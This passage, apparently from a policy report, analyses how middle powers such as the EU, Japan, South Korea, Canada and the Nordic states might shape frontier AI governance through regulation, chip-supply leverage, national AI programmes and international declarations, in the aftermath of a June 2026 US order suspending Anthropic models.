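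Brazil's lower house had planned to vote on the AI bill on 27 May 2026. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive clauses and the election calendar. On 5 November the committee was still waiting for its lead member's opinion. Under the constitution, only the executive can propose new administrative bodies, so it sent a companion bill in December 2025. According to Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*, the chamber must combine this with the main bill. Any change to the main bill would send it back to the Senate.

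Brazilian regulators have written AI rules for their own fields, which bind doctors and judges but not AI developers. Since August 2026, doctors may not let an AI system give a diagnosis directly to a patient. Courts must report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. This requirement is one of only three provisions in the survey that set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it, and the other two are European.

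Kenya, Nigeria and Chile have drafted stricter rules than Japan or Singapore, which have larger AI industries to protect. Schwab and colleagues suggest that countries may write less ambitious rules as their AI industries grow, but don't claim to have shown this. If they are right, that would limit the EU's influence, because the governments most willing to copy its rules would tend to be the ones whose markets a developer could most easily give up.

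### California, New York and Illinois

European ideas would have the most effect if they entered American law. Congress has passed nothing comparable to the EU's rules, but three states have. Under both California's SB 53 and the EU's Code, the developer writes a safety framework, follows it and reports serious incidents, though the details differ a good deal.

| | EU law and the Code | California's SB 53 |
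|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Above 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Harms | Four compulsory risks, including manipulation | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

The timing is consistent with some European influence. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, when drafts of the Code were already public, and greatly expanded it in July, the same week the final Code appeared. But Wiener's office credited the expansion to the recommendations of a working group convened by California's governor. Both texts also draw on safety frameworks that American companies had already written for themselves, which is enough to explain the shared method.

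It is easier to show that New York borrowed from California. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she presented it as building on California's framework. From January 2027, the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Code allows more time than this to report a death, but less to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

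Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement of its own, that large frontier developers undergo independent audits every year from 2028. It is the first state law to require this, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will examine the company, whereas the Code relies on independent evaluators to test the model.

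## What leverage do other countries have, alone or together?

Governments outside the United States have to bargain using whatever American companies and officials need from them, whereas New York and Illinois can pass a law about frontier developers and expect the companies to obey it. These foreign governments also need American models, and in June 2026 they learned how quickly the US government could cut off their access to some of them.

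### The June 2026 order

On 12 June, four days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, as Brookings notes, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

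According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the trigger was a warning from Amazon that it had found a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable, the public version, and give users the abilities of the more dangerous Mythos. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it saw had uncovered only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

Some of the organisations that lost access were using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in their own computer systems. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* puts their number at about 150, in more than fifteen countries, including France, Germany, Japan and India. They worked in fields such as energy, water, health and telecoms.

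Five days later the G7 leaders met in Évian, France. President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials saw the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist" (AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026)). He warned that American AI companies would lose value if Washington could cut off their customers overnight, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had similar worries. Several delegations asked Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about a "trusted partner" status that would exempt friendly countries and companies. Clubic reports that the summit ended without a deal and that Washington rejected a request for a bilateral exemption.

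In a letter dated 26 June, quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026), Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) describes these partners as around 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Foreign hospitals and power companies had to wait until the US government lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them proactively.

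Macron's warning describes real leverage, since customers who fear losing a service will pay less for it or keep a second supplier. But that pressure takes years to build, and the order took effect the same evening. The order also cut off American customers, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and Washington could then keep it in place longer with less harm to the United States.

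It is unclear whether European companies responded to the order by moving to Chinese open-weight models. They had little reason to hurry. Fable 5 had been on sale for only four days, so few businesses could have built much on it, and they could return to an older Anthropic model or use a competitor's. The suspension also ended before most large companies could have tested and approved a replacement. Siemens's use of Alibaba's Qwen shows that big European firms will build on Chinese models, but it isn't evidence that the order pushed them to do so.

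Counting only the companies that switched might miss much of the effect. Brookings recommends keeping open-weight models as a fallback in case access to proprietary ones fails. A bank that follows this advice might test Qwen, store a copy and keep paying Anthropic. It would not show up in statistics on Chinese AI, but it would be less vulnerable to the next order restricting access.

### What the chip suppliers could withhold

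American developers depend on other countries too, mostly for chips. The table lists what four suppliers could refuse to sell. The timings are rough judgements based on how factories use each product.

| Supplier | What a refusal would stop | When developers would notice | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (lithography machines) | New factories for advanced chips | After a year or more, or within months if repairs stopped too | The machines contain American parts |
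| South Korea (high-bandwidth memory) | Assembly of new AI processors | Within months, as stocks ran out | The American company Micron makes it too |
| Taiwan (chip manufacture) | Production of most new AI processors | Within months | Taiwan relies on American arms, and its main chipmaker also has factories in Arizona |
| Japan (chemicals and wafers) | Chip production in several countries | Within months, depending on stocks | Buyers can stockpile and look for substitutes |

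The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. A chipmaker can use each machine for many years, so a ban on new ones would slow the growth of computing power without reducing what already exists. A ban on spare parts and repairs would do damage sooner. Either ban would hurt Taiwan and South Korea, two other middle powers whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, before it hurt AI developers in California.

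South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Without this memory, a finished processor is useless for training a large model. Micron would need years to build enough factories to replace both Korean companies.

Taiwan could do the most harm because TSMC manufactures Nvidia's leading AI processors, but it is also the least likely to try because it depends on the United States for its defence against China.

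Japan used similar leverage in July 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime labour. Korean factories kept running. Their owners used up stocks and sought other suppliers, while the government paid for research into local substitutes. By the time Japan eased the controls in 2023, its chemical companies' best customers had a reason to depend on them less.

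None of these refusals would switch off existing models. Anthropic could keep selling Claude from the data centres it already uses, and might even raise its prices as computing power became scarce. A long refusal would hurt mainly by delaying the next generation of models.

American law can stop foreign sales more easily than it can force them. Brookings notes that the US "foreign direct product" rules cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. Washington used such a rule in 2020 to stop TSMC supplying China's Huawei. But an export control can only forbid a sale, so it could not compel ASML to ship a machine to Intel. Washington would have to retaliate, for example by withholding the American parts in ASML's machines, but that would prevent the company from building them for anybody.

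Brookings expects the United States to react even if a middle-power coalition makes no threats. Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced processors, add restrictions to cloud contracts, or pressure countries that rely on it for security. It could also impose tariffs on national security grounds under Section 232. Brookings advises middle powers against using their supplies as weapons, because doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It would prefer that they cite mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides.

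That advice is sensible for most disputes about standards. If the United States cut Europe off from American models for months, halting sales of chipmaking machines would be a proportionate response, and the threat of it might deter the cut-off. But nobody would believe that the Netherlands would disrupt the whole chip industry because OpenAI had set no measurable limit for manipulation. Supply-chain power is therefore more useful for protecting a country's access to models than for changing what the models do.

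### The temptation to keep selling

Conjecture, an AI company in London, and ControlAI, a campaign group, have nonetheless proposed that middle powers apply this pressure together to prevent the development of superintelligence. If superintelligence could kill or disempower everyone, halting chip production would no longer look disproportionate.

The usual objection is that each member of such a coalition gains by defecting. In a hypothetical example, four supplier countries consider jointly refusing to sell. Each one that takes part loses €10 billion in sales and raises the chance of an American concession by 20 percentage points. The concession would be worth €30 billion to each of the four, including any that kept selling.

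| What one country does while the other three refuse | Chance of a concession | Expected benefit | Lost sales | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses too | 80% | €24 billion | €10 billion | €14 billion |
| Keeps selling | 60% | €18 billion | 0 | **€18 billion** |

Each country does better by selling, whatever the others do. If all four reason this way, no one refuses and they all gain nothing, although each could have gained €14 billion. Washington could increase the temptation to sell by promising lower tariffs to the first country that gives in.

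The coalition could reduce the temptation by sharing the costs. Taking part adds €6 billion to a country's expected benefit but costs it €10 billion, so it needs a little over €4 billion in compensation. Countries that want the concession but sell nothing to the chip industry could pay this. Brookings suggests a related rule for a more peaceful coalition, in which members would get shared computing power and access to one another's public contracts only while they kept contributing.

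Chip suppliers also have one advantage over an oil cartel. When one oil producer cuts output, another can sell more, but South Korean memory can't replace a Dutch lithography machine. A single country could therefore still do serious damage after its partners gave up. But it would face all of the US retaliation, which is a good reason to expect every government to wait for another to go first.

### Building at home

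A government that can run its own models has less to lose in such a dispute. Most of the large national programmes will take years to provide much protection, and they all rely on American chips.

**Japan.** Noetra, a project selected by the government's technology agency, has investment from 44 companies and organisations. It is building models for robots, factories and infrastructure, and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin processors. That is seven times as many chips as Mistral used to train Large 4, but less than 1% of the three million that Leicht estimates for a frontier project. Noetra aims to have a model that handles several kinds of data around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030, according to Brookings.

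The South Korean government supports several groups of companies and has them compete to build a national model. Epoch AI's list of notable models includes four Korean models from the first half of 2026. South Korea is in an unusually good position because it also makes the memory that everyone else's processors need.

**France.** Mistral has released a large open-weight model, which other governments can keep whatever happens to the company. But Mistral depends on Nvidia's hardware and partly on Microsoft's money and customers. In June it was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's (Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*). On 3 December Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that eight big European companies would work together on AI projects, including one in which Mistral and ASML will develop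 European computing capacity (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026)).

The European Commission is inviting bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres for AI. The EU would provide about half of the €10 billion in public money, and member states would provide the rest. Private investors would add at least €20 billion. Brookings doesn't expect the first gigafactory to open until about mid-2028, and compares the €30 billion total with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026 alone.

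Canada's Prime Minister, Mark Carney, announced a $1.6 billion public investment in Cohere, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. The investment gives the government a stake in a developer that isn't trying to build the largest models.

Dependence on Nvidia is less dangerous than dependence on a hosted model. An American order can block new processors, but those already in a Japanese data centre will normally keep working for years. Noetra could therefore keep running its models through a two-week order like the one in June, or even a two-year one, though they would fall further behind. Until these data centres open, the best fallback is an open-weight model run on the computers a country already has.

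National AI programmes do little to change American models directly. They could provide a fallback, which García-Herrero and Dutta think would make a government's rules more credible. A national chatbot that nobody uses won't have that effect, but a cheaper project to regularly practise switching a tax office from one model to another might.

### Two blocs that want members

Washington and Beijing are both recruiting governments that want partners. The US-led Pax Silica initiative covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The order against Anthropic hurt Europeans' trust in Washington, but the EU still joined within weeks of it because it wanted a place in the US supply chain.

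China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan belongs to it and has also signed Pax Silica. The State Department apparently dislikes countries joining both. In August, Reuters reported on the department's draft letter against "duplicative initiatives", and Brookings sees China's organisation as the letter's immediate target.

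The letter is meant for the 35 countries that signed an American statement on AI opportunity in June, a larger group than Pax Silica's. The text they signed appears to be the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It commits them to "trusted collaboration" and to an approach that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. Few governments would object to these commitments, and it would be odd to read them as a promise to stay out of other organisations.

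Brookings points out that the draft never names China, so its wording could also cover a project run by Japan, South Korea and Europe. A middle power could reasonably worry that a shared testing laboratory would count as duplicative. But the draft is undated, and the State Department would not comment on it.

The draft Reuters described has not deterred everyone. Five weeks after that report, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed a call for international control of frontier AI that Washington did not support. Pax Silica mainly concerns supply chains, so its members can still agree on how to test AI models. They would have much less freedom to do so if Washington tied access to chips or models to their votes in standards bodies.

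### Agreements without the two leaders

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched that call on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. It came after the summer's break-ins by AI agents and a series of warnings from people in the industry. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three demands:

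1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene governments when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

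Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is generous, because that agency inspects nuclear sites under binding agreements, while the leaders who signed the call have agreed only to explore an institution. They have set no capability threshold and created no testing regime, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

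The Finnish list from launch day has 22 names, from the Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government published the call a day later with 21 countries. Accounts differ on whether France is a signatory. It isn't on the Finnish list, and Hindustan Times lists it as absent, along with Britain, China and the United States.

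The first demand is the easiest to act on, because a government can make testing mandatory for any model sold in its territory. Among the signatories, only the EU has clearly done so. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil-rights group, argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, and that the EU and the US government could enforce their existing laws now. The leaders could negotiate an agreement and enforce existing laws at the same time, though a government with few AI specialists may have to choose which task to give them.

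### The Paris declaration

On 9 November Macron assembled about fifty people, some by video, for a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Unlike the September call, it was signed by companies as well as governments. Six countries signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France were already on the Finnish list.

The ten companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) adds four civil-society groups, using a list from the Canadian prime minister's office. Google and Meta didn't sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and neither did the American and Chinese governments.

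More countries attended the meeting than gave their support. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, as did the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Global News names Japan as a signatory, but the Canadian list does not include it. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi stressed after the meeting that countries might take different approaches to overseeing models (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)). The list of participants included no official EU representative, according to *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. This omission was strange because the meeting was about evaluations and incident reports, and the EU has binding rules on both.

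ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the commitments in some detail:

- **Evaluation.** Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for testing models, building on the international network of testing institutes. It will pay particular attention to hacking, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and to loss of control.
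- **Publication.** Signatories will publish results that aren't sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
- **Developers.** They will disclose the known abilities, limits and risks of their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, build ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal oversight.
- **Governments.** They will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.
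- **Incidents.** Signatories will improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation.

Seven of the ten companies had already promised much of this when they signed the EU's Code of Practice. The public repository would be the most useful addition. Under the Code, companies send their full reports to the AI Office in confidence. If they published comparable results, any ministry or university could see how two models performed on the same test. However, the promise covers only results that aren't sensitive, and companies may classify their worst results as sensitive.

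The Élysée announced no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that it would "never work" without regulators to follow it up. He is probably right about companies that find it expensive to keep a promise. But public promises can still help a regulator. If OpenAI has announced that it can interrupt its agents, the Commission can ask to see how, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that the request was unreasonable.

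### What the UN and the Council of Europe can bind

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss it. The panel had published its first thematic brief by September 2026, when Secretary-General António Guterres invited experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to contribute to its work (El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة*, an Egyptian report). He also welcomed the Finnish–Norwegian call.

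The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention. It applies mainly to governments and to companies that act for them. Each country that ratifies it chooses whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to other private companies or to deal with those companies in another way. The treaty exempts national security, as well as research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

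| Instrument | Participants | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish–Norwegian call | Leaders of at least 20 countries and the Commission | Nobody |
| Paris Call | Six governments, ten companies, four civil-society groups | Nobody in law, though companies have made public promises |
| UN scientific panel | Independent experts | Nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, with companies and civil society | Nobody |
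| Framework Convention on AI | States that ratify it | Those states, which must then apply it through their own law |

The UN panel could still influence normative standards. If its experts agreed that a certain ability was dangerous, a small country could cite them instead of relying on a developer's risk tiers or hiring its own specialists. But the panel has no right to test unreleased models, so it will depend on what companies and testing institutes choose to share.

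### The precedent of landmines

Smaller countries have sometimes written rules that larger ones later followed, at least in part. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to agree on a ban on anti-personnel landmines within about a year. UN talks required consensus, so any large military power could block them. Canada and its partners therefore negotiated separately and let countries join only if they accepted the whole ban. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, and the others refused. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty without the United States, China or Russia.

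The United States never joined the treaty, but it stopped making the mines, and in 2014 Barack Obama announced that American forces would not use them outside the Korean peninsula. Later presidents reversed that policy, restored it and made exceptions to it. Some smaller countries have also changed their positions. Finland left the treaty in January 2026 because it fears Russia. Eight months later, its president helped to launch the call on AI.

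Norway and Canada were central to the 1997 landmine treaty, and both have signed the two AI declarations. Controlling frontier AI is harder than banning landmines. A country could carry out most of the landmine ban by itself, by destroying its own mines and refusing to buy more, and campaigners could show the public what mines did to children. Most countries that want to control frontier AI have no frontier model to give up, and the worst harms they fear haven't happened. They can still refuse to buy, though. If Canada, Germany and Singapore all refused to buy models that no independent expert had tested, developers would have a commercial reason to let testers in, even if Washington and Beijing signed no agreement.
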